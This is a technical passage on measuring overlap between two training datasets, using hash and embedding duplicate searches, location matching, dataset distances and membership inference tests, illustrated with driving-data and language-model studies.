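Most published searches are for leakage, meaning images that are in both the training and test sets. Finding images shared by two training sets is much the same task. Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software*, searched two driving datasets with pHash and counted pairs whose codes differed by at most 10 bits. For Cirrus, they put five recorded sequences in the training set and two from other places in the test set. Only 47 pairs matched, and none had identical codes. For KITTI, they used the first 5,231 images for training and the other 2,250 for testing. More than 27,000 pairs matched, and 851 had identical codes.

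Those figures count pairs, so one image may be counted many times. Some matches may also be separate video frames of one scene, though two models trained on those frames could still share gaps that come from that scene. A second experiment supports the finding of overlap in KITTI. When Babu and colleagues copied a tenth of the Cirrus test images into the training set, the detector's accuracy score rose from 0.486 to 0.595. Doing the same with KITTI raised the score only from 0.852 to 0.856, as one would expect if the training set already contained near-copies of the test images. However, KITTI's higher starting score also left less room to improve.

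Adimoolam and colleagues found far more overlap in the AICrowd Mapping Challenge, a set of satellite images for locating buildings. Of its 60,317 validation images, 93% had a match in the training set, but only 34% of the 280,741 training images had a match in the validation set. Reporting only the second figure would hide that almost the entire validation set was compromised. These counts included only images with identical codes, so they missed rotated and flipped copies. Including such copies raised the share of duplicates within the training set from 59% to 90%.

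The same search found a few false matches in two other datasets, one of aerial photographs and one of satellite images. The matched images showed open water or grassland, or were tiles with no data. Dark or foggy street scenes could cause similar false matches between A and B. The assessor should still look at such matches before dismissing them, because the detectors are most likely to fail on those scenes.

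Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, searched seven datasets with embeddings from CLIP, a network trained on captioned images. Five common test collections had between 1.8% and 10.7% of their images in LAION, a web collection of about 400 million. The true figures are probably higher, because the search misses many edited copies. In a test on edited copies of 5,000 photographs, only 16% passed the threshold for near-identical images and 8% passed the stricter one for identical images. However, the edits included large rotations and inverted colours, which few suppliers would apply to training data.

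Their search also shows why an assessor should compare the labels of matched images. In ImageNet, an image-classification dataset, they found 789 validation images with identical copies in the training set, and 778 of these had different labels from their copies. A standard network trained on the training set correctly classified all 11 images with matching labels, but only 29% of the other 778. Two detectors trained on the same photographs with different labels may therefore make different mistakes on them.

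### Comparing two datasets instead of cleaning one

Developers built most of these tools to remove duplicates from a single dataset, so the tools may delete all but one copy and report only how many they deleted. To measure overlap, an assessor needs a list of matching pairs that shows which dataset each item came from. A total for the merged data can greatly overstate the overlap because it includes duplicates within each dataset. While building MONET, Aubin and colleagues used web addresses and pHash to remove about 19.7 million duplicates within individual sources but only 1.9 million between sources.

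*PUFFER* (Yang, Aldape and Millidge, 2026) presents a text tool that is closer to what an assessor needs. It checks each new dataset against an index of earlier ones and records which datasets contributed to each part of the index. However, it stops at the first match for each document and treats documents that agree on one band as duplicates without verifying the pair. An assessor would have to modify it to record and verify every match.

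Missing a copy is also more serious here than in ordinary data cleaning, where it wastes a little computing power. A missed copy between A and B could support a false claim of independence. False matches matter less because the assessor can look at the images and reject them. Ramos and colleagues chose strict thresholds for their leakage study because they wanted every reported match to be real. An assessor who hopes to rule out overlap needs looser thresholds and more time to review the matches.

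Copies shared between two datasets are also more likely to have all been edited in the same way than copies within one dataset. Within one web collection, some copies of a picture may be cropped and others resized, so a search will usually find at least some of them. But B's supplier may have put every image through the same program, which cropped it, blurred faces and changed the colours. If the search can't match images after that combination of edits, it could miss every shared image.

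### Planting copies to measure recall

The assessor can measure recall by taking images from A, editing them as the supplier might have done, hiding them among B's images and counting how many the search finds. Adimoolam and colleagues ran a similar test on 10,000 satellite images, 5,000 of them planted copies, and their pHash search had a recall of 0.9997. However, every planted copy was either exact, flipped or rotated by a multiple of 90 degrees, and the search was designed to catch those kinds of copies, so the result doesn't show how many cropped copies it would find.

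The planted edits should therefore resemble the supplier's own processing. B's surviving images may hold clues to that processing, such as a common size, a common JPEG quality or blurred number plates. If the evidence is unclear, the assessor can test several edits and report recall separately for each. The planted images should also include the scenes that matter most, because recall may be lower for them.

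Recall should be measured on images that were not used to set the threshold. Kazempourradi and colleagues kept separate images for setting their thresholds and for checking false matches. They also treated all edited versions of one image as a single unit when calculating uncertainty, because a search tends to find or miss them together. By the same reasoning, 100 photographs edited in ten ways each count as far fewer than 1,000 independent tests.

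For A and B, suppose the assessor plants edited copies of 1,000 of A's images, including 200 of pedestrians at night. A colleague who doesn't know which images are planted runs the search with the threshold already fixed, then reviews the candidate pairs. The colleague finds only 140 of the 200 night copies but 780 of the other 800. Overall recall is 92%, but for pedestrians at night it is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 64% to 76%.

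The real comparison produces several thousand candidate pairs, many of them showing dark or empty roads. The colleague reviews them all and finds no copies of A's images among B's surviving 250,000.

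## Finding different files that carry the same content

The copy search found none of A's images among B's surviving 250,000, but it could only detect images made from the same original photograph. If the carmaker and B's supplier had each filmed the same junction a month apart, the search would not have matched their recordings. Yet a bus shelter might hide waiting pedestrians in both, and both detectors would then lack examples of people stepping out from behind it.

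Pairs like these are semantic duplicates. In text, they include paraphrases and translations, and a translation may share no words with the original. Neighbouring video frames can also be semantic duplicates. The nuScenes driving dataset has two labelled frames per second, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres between them. Everything in the picture shifts, but both frames show the same street and the same people.

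The assessor needs a definition of "the same content" before anyone judges pairs. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) counted a training item as a duplicate of a test question if learning to solve the item would be enough to solve the question. For pedestrian detectors, the assessor might count two images as one shared scene if they show the same place from nearly the same viewpoint.

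### Searching with embeddings

The assessor first runs every item in both datasets through one encoder, a network that turns each item into an embedding. The usual measure of how alike two embeddings u and v are is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The result is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For each item in one dataset, a program then retrieves its nearest neighbours, which are the items in the other dataset with the highest cosine similarity to it.

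A high similarity doesn't prove that two items are duplicates. Two different zebra crossings in the rain may score higher than one crossing photographed in rain and in sunshine. People or a language model therefore have to judge the pairs, and there are usually too many to judge them all. The assessor can sort the items into bands by the similarity of their nearest neighbour and have a random sample from each band judged. Suppose band h contains N_h items, and a share p_h of the n_h sampled items turn out to have a duplicate. Then

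estimated total = Σ N_h p_h

standard error = √( Σ N_h² p_h(1 − p_h) / n_h )

For example, the first of the two language models that screen maintenance reports has a training set of 100,000 reports. Reviewers check 1,000 of them against their nearest neighbours in the second model's training set.

| Similarity of nearest neighbour | Reports | Sampled | Found to have a duplicate | Estimated total | Standard error |
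|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 2,000 | 200 | 150 | 1,500 | 61 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 18,000 | 300 | 30 | 1,800 | 312 |
| Below 0.7 | 80,000 | 500 | 1 | 160 | 160 |
| All | 100,000 | 1,000 | 181 | 3,460 | 356 |

We estimate that about 3.5% of the first model's reports have a duplicate, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2,760 to 4,160 reports. A simple random sample of 1,000 reports would have given a standard error of about 578 reports. More than half of the estimated duplicates have a similarity below 0.9, so a search with that cutoff would have missed them.

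The interval's upper limit is too low because the estimate for the lowest band relies on a single duplicate. One duplicate in 500 is compatible with a true rate as high as 1.1%, which would mean about 890 duplicates in that band instead of 160. The reviewers also checked too many reports in the top band, where they already knew that most reports had duplicates. The most efficient plan makes each band's sample proportional to N_h√(p_h(1 − p_h)). That gives samples of about 88, 549 and 363 reports, and would have reduced the standard error to about 311. The assessor doesn't know the rates p_h in advance, but a small pilot sample can give rough values.

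Errors by the judge also change the total. If a judge recognises a share d of real duplicates and wrongly accepts a share f of other pairs, then a band where the judge accepts a share r has a true rate of about

p = (r − f) / (d − f)

In the middle band, r is 10%. If the judge recognises 90% of duplicates and wrongly accepts 5% of other pairs, the true rate would be only 5.9%, or about 1,060 reports instead of 1,800. The same judge would wrongly accept about 4,000 of the 80,000 reports in the lowest band, more than the whole estimated total. An assessor who uses a language model as the judge should therefore have people check some of its decisions in every band.

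### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues ran this kind of search on the published training data of Olmo 3, a language model. They embedded a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all the data from later training stages, about 260 gigabytes of text, with the encoder llama-embed-nemotron-8B. This took two days on eight high-end processors.

They then searched five training datasets for duplicates of the test questions from two programming benchmarks, MBPP (short Python exercises) and CodeForces (competition problems). For each question, Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged up to 100 close matches from each dataset, and a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, rechecked the pairs that Flash had accepted. The researchers also labelled 190 pairs by hand. Flash recognised at least 96% of the pairs that set the same task and wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of non-duplicates.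 It was weaker where the test question was a special case of a broader training problem, missing 30.4% of such pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP.

Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP question and for 75.9% of CodeForces questions in the data they searched. They describe these figures as lower bounds, because the judge missed some duplicates and they searched only part of the pretraining data. But false matches raise the figures. A judge that wrongly accepted just 1% of 500 unrelated candidates would find five false duplicates for a question that had none. The second check will have removed some of these, but the CodeForces figure could still be too high. False matches are less likely to explain the MBPP result, since about 40% of the sampled close matches were duplicates.

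Search depth made a large difference. Only 28.4% of CodeForces questions had a duplicate as their single closest match, so an assessor who checks one neighbour per item could miss most of the overlap. Searches for shared wording did far worse. MinHash with a similarity threshold of 0.8, combined with a check for shared runs of 13 words, removed 0.09% of the CodeForces duplicates and almost none of the MBPP ones.

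The study also tested what models learn from semantic duplicates. The researchers generated new stories from the logical structure of half the murder mysteries in MuSR and trained Olmo 3 on the new stories. Its accuracy on that half rose from 66% to about 86%, nearly as high as after training on exact copies. It improved just as much on the other half, so it had apparently learned how to solve this kind of puzzle. Training on the most similar texts in Olmo's own data, none of which were duplicates of MuSR stories, left accuracy between 65% and 69%. An assessor should therefore count only confirmed duplicates, not all similar items.

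Rewritten items were less effective on the other benchmarks. On MBPP, exact copies raised accuracy on the copied questions by 16.6 percentage points, compared with 8.7 for semantic duplicates. On the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic, exact copies added 11.5 points, while rewritten puzzles did little and one combination of changes lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. (Olmo 3's training data already contained exact copies of about half of these puzzles.)

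In a more realistic test, the researchers mixed rewritten MuSR stories into ordinary training data, with four duplicates of each chosen story per 10,000 training examples. This rate matched their estimate of how often duplicates of an MBPP question occur naturally. Three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on MuSR mysteries left out of their training than the same models trained without the duplicates. For Olmo 3, more than half of this gap arose because the comparison model got worse late in training. Since a model can learn nearly as much from a rewritten item as from a copy, it is plausible that two models trained on different versions of one mistaken instruction would both repeat the mistake. The experiments don't show this directly, because they measured test scores.

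Another method needs less computation. It matches passages word by word but accepts similar words. Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026), in *SoftMatcha 2*, combined a suffix array with embeddings of single words, and also allowed for inserted or deleted words. They checked 2,564 benchmark questions against 1.4 trillion tokens (words and punctuation marks) of web text. Exact matching flagged 338 questions, and the soft search flagged another 36. The researchers inspected those 36 by hand and found that 18 were lightly reworded versions of the question, 11 used the same template with different numbers, and seven were false matches. In one template case, the question gave the sum and difference of two numbers as 25 and 11, while the web text gave 139 and 19.

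The soft search found far fewer extra cases than the Olmo study, although the two used different benchmarks, training data and definitions. One likely reason is that the soft search compares individual words in order. Yoneda and colleagues note that it can't match "U.S." with "United States", so it probably misses most loose paraphrases. But 29 of the 36 extra cases it found were real, and 36 cases are easy to check by hand.

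### The same streets in different recordings

The driving datasets nuScenes and Argoverse 2 divide their recordings by time, so their training and test data share many of the same streets even though they share no moments. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* compared map-drawing models on these original splits and on new ones that separated training and test data by place. The results for MapTRv2, one of the strongest models, were as follows.

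| Dataset | Test samples within 5 m of a training sample, original split | Score, original split | Score, places separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 85.5% | 72.7 | 26.2 |
| Argoverse 2 | 41.9% | 65.3 | 55.2 |

Across the models tested, the average drop was more than 35 points on nuScenes and 12 on Argoverse 2, which covers a larger area. Another experiment trained MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the nuScenes drives to test the value of neighbouring frames. Its score rose by up to 24.9 points on the original split but by no more than 0.7 when the training and test places were separate, so the extra frames mainly helped it memorise the streets in its training data.

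Models that plan a car's path also benefit from having seen a place. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) found that 89.6% of test scenes in NAVSIMv1, a standard planning benchmark, were within 4 metres of a training scene. They trained planners on the original split and on one separated by place, then tested both versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. The three planners with sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower when trained on the separated split, and a planner without sensors scored 1.5 points lower. For one of the three, DiffusionDrive, the gap was 6.9 points where an original training drive had passed the same spot in the same direction, and 0.7 elsewhere.

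Poh and colleagues cite some contrary evidence from Löwens and colleagues, who removed Pittsburgh from a planner's training data and found no drop in its score on a test that included computer-generated views of real scenes. When Poh and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from the training data of two other planners and tested them on the original recordings, both lost about 11 points there. The results may differ because the artificial views make it harder for a planner to recognise a place from its training data.

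Overlap should matter less for moving objects such as pedestrians, so *MapLightning* (2026) keeps the original nuScenes split for detecting objects and uses a split separated by place for drawing maps. However, two of the planners trained on separated places also lost about 1.4 points through more collisions on the road, compared with 0.5 for the planner without sensors. Familiarity with a street may therefore help a model with more than the street's layout.

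If both datasets include locations, the assessor can search for shared places without an encoder. The amount of overlap found depends on the distance that counts as a match. The studies above used 4 or 5 metres. In the KITScenes dataset, described in *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026), training and validation scenes are at least 40 metres apart, and test scenes are at least 50 metres from the rest. Two cameras 30 metres apart can easily film the same crossing, so the assessor should report the overlap at several distances.

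*Failure Modes for Deep Learning-Based Online Mapping* (Hubbertz, Han and Meisen, 2026) compared the lane and kerb layouts of nuScenes scenes. Validation scenes far from any training scene usually had less familiar layouts, with a correlation of 0.72 between distance and unfamiliarity. But scenes in different places can have identical layouts, and a scene next to a familiar one can have a new layout. For A and B, location data could show that both teams filmed the same junction, while an embedding search might also find two junctions built to the same plan. The assessor should record these cases separately, because only the first is evidence that the datasets cover the same place.

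### Distances between whole datasets

Some measures compare two datasets as a whole, without matching individual items. A common one is maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, used to test whether two samples come from different distributions. It starts with a kernel, a function that gives a high score to similar items and a low one to dissimilar items. The squared distance between datasets X and Y is then

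MMD² = (average score within X) + (average score within Y) − 2 × (average score between X and Y)

If the datasets contain the same kinds of items in the same proportions, an item from X resembles items from Y as much as it resembles others from X. The terms then cancel and the distance is close to zero.

Two datasets can have a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) near zero without sharing any items. If a team photographs a city for a year and assigns the images from alternate days to two models, the datasets will be statistically alike although every photograph is different. This similarity is still relevant to independence, because neither dataset will contain kinds of scenes that don't occur in that city.

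Datasets can also share thousands of items while being far apart. Suppose a share e of B's images were a random selection from A's, and the rest came from somewhere quite different. MMD is the distance between the averages of the two datasets in a space defined by the kernel, as Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, explain. Mixing in A's images moves B's average a fraction e of the way towards A's, so

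MMD(A, B) = (1 − e) × MMD(A, rest of B)

If 12,500 of B's 250,000 images came from A, the distance would be only 5% smaller than without them. An assessor wouldn't notice, because there is no version of B without those images to compare with. New photographs of the same kinds of scenes would reduce the distance by about as much as copies would.

The statistical test can also mislead when it finds no significant difference, because the samples may have been too small to reveal one. Liu and Gandy propose assuming that two distributions differ by at least a chosen margin, and calling them similar only if the data contradict this. Such a test could support a claim that A and B learned from similar material, but it couldn't show that they learned from the same images.

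MMD on image embeddings also ignores labels. *An Empirical Comparison of Methods for Quantifying the Similarity of Numeric Datasets* (2026) describes an alternative, the optimal transport dataset distance, which measures how far the items of one dataset would have to move to turn it into the other. The distance between two items depends partly on how different their labels are, which is measured by comparing all the items that carry each label. This would help reveal whether two teams used "pedestrian" for different sets of people. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Lightspeed Geometric Dataset Distance via Sliced Optimal Transport*, developed a faster version and found that it correlated with how well training on one dataset carried over to another. The distance is therefore useful for judging whether models would learn similar things from two datasets, but it doesn't identify shared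 items.

### Where embedding searches fail

A similarity threshold that works for one kind of material may be useless for another. In the Olmo study, the closest matches to the MuSR mysteries scored only about 0.4, and none were duplicates. Among the programming questions, the share of duplicates rose steeply between scores of 0.4 and 0.7, but even above 0.8 it was only 60% to 85%. For ZebraLogic, many close matches were much easier puzzles of the same type. A different encoder would change all these figures. A threshold may be especially hard to set for driving images, because nearly all of them show a road, some sky and a few vehicles, so unrelated pairs could score high.

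Spiesberger and colleagues suggest replacing thresholds with a small model trained to recognise duplicates. Their model for MBPP found 89% of the duplicates in a held-out set, and about 98% of the pairs it flagged were duplicates. It was trained on more than 13,000 labelled pairs and would need new ones for street scenes.

Every encoder also misses some matching pairs. One trained mainly on English may place a German maintenance report far from its English translation. An image encoder summarises the whole picture, so it may give little weight to a distant pedestrian who occupies a few dozen pixels. The camera traces that Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues found in embeddings could also push two photographs of one junction apart if different cameras took them. Taking a larger sample doesn't help if the encoder never places the match among the neighbours that reviewers see. A second encoder, trained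 differently, may retrieve some of the pairs that the first misses.

The assessor can measure these losses with planted pairs, as in the copy search, but each pair must be two different photographs of the same scene. The carmaker has unused footage, filmed on other days, of places that appear in A's training images. The assessor processes 300 images from this footage to resemble B's images and mixes them with 3,000 drawn at random from B's surviving 250,000. Reviewers who don't know which images are planted compare each one with its five nearest neighbours among A's training images.

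The reviewers catch 210 of the 300 planted pairs (70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 65% to 75%). In 60 of the 90 misses, the matching image wasn't among the five neighbours, and in the other 30 the reviewers saw it but didn't recognise the place. Looking at more neighbours might recover some of the 60. Most of the misses pair a daytime photograph with one taken at night, so the search is weakest in the conditions where a shared gap would matter most. Among the 3,000 images from B, the reviewers find no scene from A's training images. This limits how common shared scenes can be in B's surviving images, but it doesn't show that there are none.

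## Testing a model for traces of single training records

The assessor cannot search B's 750,000 lost training images, but the carmaker still has B. A model may behave slightly differently on an image it trained on, and membership inference tests for that difference. The assessor runs B on one of A's images and judges whether B does better on it than it would have without training on it.

### How training leaves a trace

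Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. Each step calculates the loss (a penalty for wrong or low-confidence answers) on a batch of records and moves the weights in the direction that reduces it. For a classifier, the usual loss on one record is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. If training raises p from 0.90 to 0.98, the loss falls from 0.105 to 0.020.

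Some of that improvement comes from patterns that many images share, such as the outline of a person, and learning these also lowers the loss on unseen images. The rest comes from details specific to the record, and only this part shows that the model trained on it.

A low loss on a record is weak evidence by itself that a model trained on it, because some records are easy. A model may have a lower loss on an unseen picture of a pedestrian in full sun than on a foggy one it trained on many times. The assessor therefore uses a reference model, trained without the image, to estimate what B's loss would have been if B hadn't trained on it. Detector A can't be the reference model because it trained on every image under test.

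### The likelihood-ratio attack

Privacy researchers call these tests attacks because they developed them to show that models leak personal data. In an early version, described in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) trained a second model to recognise how a classifier's predictions differ between records it trained on and new ones. The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, came later. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) describes it as the main benchmark for newer methods, and Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) explain how it works in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*.

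The assessor first gathers data similar to the target model's training data, adds the records under test, and trains many reference models, each on a random half of the collection. Jebreel and Sánchez trained 256 reference models, so that each image was in the training data of 128 of them.

Next, the assessor runs every reference model on the record and converts its confidence p in the correct label to a score:

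φ = log(p / (1 − p))

This rescales the loss, which spreads out the values near p = 1 and makes the distribution of scores roughly normal. The scores from models trained with the record have mean μ_in and standard deviation σ_in, and those from models trained without it have mean μ_out and standard deviation σ_out.

The assessor then runs the target model on the record and calculates how much better its score fits the first distribution than the second:

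Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(φ; μ_out, σ_out²)

Here N is the height of the normal curve at φ. Suppose the scores average 3 in models trained on an image and 2 in models that weren't, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If the target's confidence is 0.98, its score is about 3.9 and the ratio is about 4, so this score is about four times as likely from a model that trained on the image as from one that didn't.

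Finally, the assessor compares the ratio with a threshold, set so that only a small share of unseen records, such as 1%, would exceed it. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) notes that, by a standard result in statistics, no other test detects more members at the same false positive rate. That result assumes the two distributions are correct, but the assessor has to estimate them from reference models that imitate the target. According to *ImpMIA* (2025), the success of such attacks depends heavily on how the reference models were trained, and B's supplier may not disclose its training settings.

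An "offline" version takes less computation. It uses only models trained without the record and measures how unusual the target's score would be among their scores. The assessor can reuse these models for new records, but the results are usually worse. Other methods need fewer reference models. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) describes one, RMIA, that achieves comparable detection with one to four reference models. In *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a few models to imitate the target closely and reported better results than existing attacks with less than 5% of the computation.

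### Attacks without a reference model

The simplest attack flags every record whose loss is below one fixed value. Versions for language models try to correct for how hard each text is to predict, using only the text and the target model. The zlib ratio divides a document's log-probability by the length of its compressed text. Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of the least likely tokens, typically the lowest 20%. A "surprise" score takes each token's log-probability and subtracts the average log-probability under the model's predictions for that position.

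Researchers often summarise such attacks by their AUC, the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing. AUC can be a poor guide to whether a test identifies any members reliably. In one of Jebreel and Sánchez's experiments on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small everyday pictures, using a single threshold for all images gave an AUC of 0.60, while offline LiRA's was 0.56. But at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the single threshold identified only about 0.1% of members, no better than guessing, while offline LiRA identified 3.3%.

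Losses alone may still be enough to judge whether reference models are worth training. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (Dodd, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) used the losses of image classifiers on training and test data to predict what share of members LiRA would detect. For one group of models, the typical error was 3.6 percentage points. That is accurate enough to identify a very vulnerable model, but not to distinguish a detection rate of 0.3% from one of 3%.

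### The OLMo 2 experiment

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest measurement of the trace left by training on a record once. The study used OLMo 2 1B, a language model with about one billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI. Because the institute published the training data and the random seed that fixed its order, the researchers could repeat a late 50-billion-token stage of training and change only selected passages.

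They assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, mainly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and StackExchange posts. The documents in a pair came from the same kind of source, had similar lengths and were about equally difficult for the model beforehand. A coin flip decided which one replaced some of the original training text and which was held out. The control was closer than any real assessor would have: the institute's own run from the same seed, with identical data except at the replaced positions, about 0.2% of the total.

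The main results come from 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model. The researchers inserted one document of each pair once. To check that the documents were new, they searched the model's earlier training data for shared passages of at least 40 words. They then measured how much more probable each document was under the retrained model than under the twin. This increase was larger for the inserted document than for its partner in 85.4% of pairs. The average difference was 0.0221 in log-probability per token, or about 2% in the probability of each token.

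The average effect was clear, but it was rarely enough to identify an individual inserted document. Although the AUC was 0.767, a single threshold for all documents detected only 3.8% of the inserted ones at a 1% false positive rate. The difference within pairs had a standard deviation of 0.0309, which was larger than the average effect.

Dividing each document's score by its standard error, to account for token-to-token noise, raised the share of inserted documents detected to 8.8%. Setting a separate threshold for each group of documents raised it to 16.5%, and combining the two methods raised it to 31.4%. Short documents gained most from separate thresholds. With separate thresholds alone, 52% of inserted StackExchange posts were detected, compared with 5.5% of full arXiv papers.

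A single threshold worked badly because documents the model had never trained on also became more probable. Held-out arXiv papers gained 0.0421 per token, while including a paper in the training data added only 0.0232 more. The retrained model had seen thousands of other new arXiv papers, which probably made it better at arXiv papers in general. Similarly, B might do unusually well on A's images because it trained on images of similar streets. To distinguish this from training on A's images themselves, the assessor needs comparable images that B never saw, which may not exist.

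The quality of the reference model also made a large difference. The next table uses the scores before either refinement. Its last column gives the number of matched pairs needed for an 80% chance (80% power) of detecting that the model trained on one side of the pairs, at a 5% false positive rate.

| Reference | AUC | Inserted documents caught at a 1% false positive rate | Pairs for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
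| Same-seed twin | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |
| Model retrained on the original data in another order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| Published model from before this training stage | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |
| None (best of seven scores) | 0.566 | 1.6% | Not reported |

The number of pairs depends on d, the average difference within pairs divided by its standard deviation:

pairs ≈ ((1.645 + 0.842) / d)²

The two constants correspond to the 5% false positive rate and the 80% power. With the twin, d is 0.0221/0.0309, or about 0.71, which gives 13 pairs after rounding up. With the older published model, d is 0.27, so the test needs more than six times as many pairs. All these figures are for tests in which each suspected document has a matched partner that the model never saw.

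Repeated exposure made individual documents much easier to identify. For arXiv papers, the share identified at a 1% false positive rate rose from 6% after one exposure to 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight. The higher figures are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each level.

Later training weakened the traces. Documents inserted near the start of the stage had at most 21% of their peak effect left by its end. They were still about as detectable as documents inserted later, because training was changing the model's weights more when they were inserted. Banaei and colleagues then gave both models the further training that turns OLMo 2 into a chat assistant. This preserved 89% of the average effect, though the AUC fell to 0.697. The documents with the strongest traces after this training were often not the ones with the strongest traces before it.

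The form of the record also mattered. When the model trained on the LaTeX source of a paper, testing it with text from the PDF recovered only about 35% of the effect. B's supplier may have cropped or recompressed its images, so testing B with A's versions could also miss part of the trace.

The study covers one modest-sized language model and one stage of its training. Each inserted document came at the start of a block of training text, as it did in the tests, which may have made it easier to detect. The retrained reference model used exactly the original data, which an outsider could rarely reproduce. However, the researchers didn't try attacks that use a model's internal activity, and a better attack might detect more.

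### What one result is worth

The value of a positive result depends on how likely membership was beforehand. Let π be that prior probability, t the share of members the test catches and f its false positive rate. Then

P(member after a positive) = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

P(member after a negative) = π(1 − t) / (π(1 − t) + (1 − π)(1 − f))

With the twin and a single threshold, t is 3.8% and f is 1%. If the prior probability of membership is 50%, a positive result raises it to 0.038/(0.038 + 0.010), or about 79%. A negative result lowers it only to 0.962/(0.962 + 0.990), or about 49%. The next table compares these figures with those for the refined test and for eight exposures.

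| Test, at a 1% false positive rate | Prior probability | After a positive | After a negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exposure, single threshold (catches 3.8%) | 50% | 79% | 49% |
| | 5% | 17% | 4.9% |
| One exposure, both refinements (catches 31.4%) | 50% | 97% | 41% |
| | 5% | 62% | 3.5% |
| Eight exposures, arXiv papers (catches 79%) | 50% | 99% | 18% |
| | 5% | 81% | 1.1% |

With a prior of 5%, most positives from the basic test are false. A negative is almost no evidence that a record wasn't a member, whatever the prior, because the test misses about 96% of members. The test is therefore of little help to an assessor who hopes to show that B didn't learn from A's images, since only negative results could support that.

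### Image classifiers and detectors

Vision models usually train on the same images many times, which should strengthen the traces but doesn't guarantee strong ones. Jebreel and Sánchez trained image classifiers for up to 100 passes through the data, and some revealed very little. *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) argues that repetition should also strengthen the traces in robot-control models, which often train repeatedly on small datasets, and describes membership inference on them as largely unexplored.

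Their results depended on overfitting, which happens when a model fits its training records much better than new ones. They compared ordinary training with two stronger recipes. One added measures against overfitting, such as altering the images more heavily and switching off parts of the network at random. The other used similar measures but started from a pretrained model. The table shows the share of members that the full version of LiRA identified at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

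| Dataset | Ordinary training | Measures against overfitting | Measures and a pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, everyday objects | 10.3% | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100, more kinds of object | 15.8% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| GTSRB, German traffic signs | 0.27% | Not tested | 0.11% |

The traffic-sign models most resemble a safety channel, and they revealed the least about their training records. They were about 99% accurate on new images, and the test's AUC was only 0.53 on the ordinary version. On the version that started from a pretrained model, a positive result would raise a 50% prior probability that a record was used in training to only 52%.

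These figures come from thresholds fitted to each target model's own data. When Jebreel and Sánchez took the thresholds from the reference models instead, the false positive rate differed from the intended rate. For CIFAR-10 models with measures against overfitting, it averaged 0.033% instead of 0.001%. The assessor of B can avoid much of this error by setting the threshold on images B can't have seen, such as comparable footage filmed after B's training ended.

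The images flagged also changed from run to run. Jebreel and Sánchez repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times with the same settings but different random seeds. LiRA flagged 4,833 images in at least one run and only 367 in all 12. If B's supplier had retrained B on the same data, the test might therefore have flagged different images. LiRA's ranking of images from most to least exposed was more stable.

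Average results can hide a few records that are easy to identify. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, trained 200 models on random subsets of each of seven medical datasets. Overall, the attacks did little better than guessing, but for a few patients they were almost always right. Larger models exposed more patients. In a set of skin photographs, the share of patients for whom the attack's AUC was at least 0.95 rose from zero with the smallest model to one in 10 with one of the largest.

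Rare groups in the medical data were often overrepresented among the most exposed records. If driving data behaves similarly, unusual scenes, where shared gaps are most worrying, might be easier to trace than ordinary ones. An assessor could use reference models to find which of A's images usually leave strong traces, then test B on those. They should choose the images before seeing B's scores.

Knolle and colleagues also attacked two published chest X-ray models, using a third public model as the only reference, and obtained AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. But the members and non-members came from different datasets, so these AUCs may partly reflect differences between the datasets.

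An assessor who has the weights can also examine the model's activations, the values that an image produces inside the model. In *Membership Inference Test*, Mancera, DeAlcala and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to separate members from non-members by their activations. This network was right 70% to 80% of the time on CIFAR and GTSRB images, with equal numbers of members and non-members. Those figures don't show how many members it would identify at a low false positive rate. The method also needs known members for training, and B's surviving images could serve as these if the assessor can find non-members from similar footage.

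There is much less evidence for object detectors, the kind of model in the example. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Object Detection Models* (Park and Kang, 2020) presented the first attack on them. Park and Kang drew a detector's predicted boxes on a blank image and trained a classifier to judge from the drawing whether the detector had trained on the original image. The attack showed that detectors can reveal whether an image was in their training data, but it is little evidence about a large modern detector trained to avoid overfitting. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier successful attacks on segmentation models, which label every pixel, but its own method is for classifiers.

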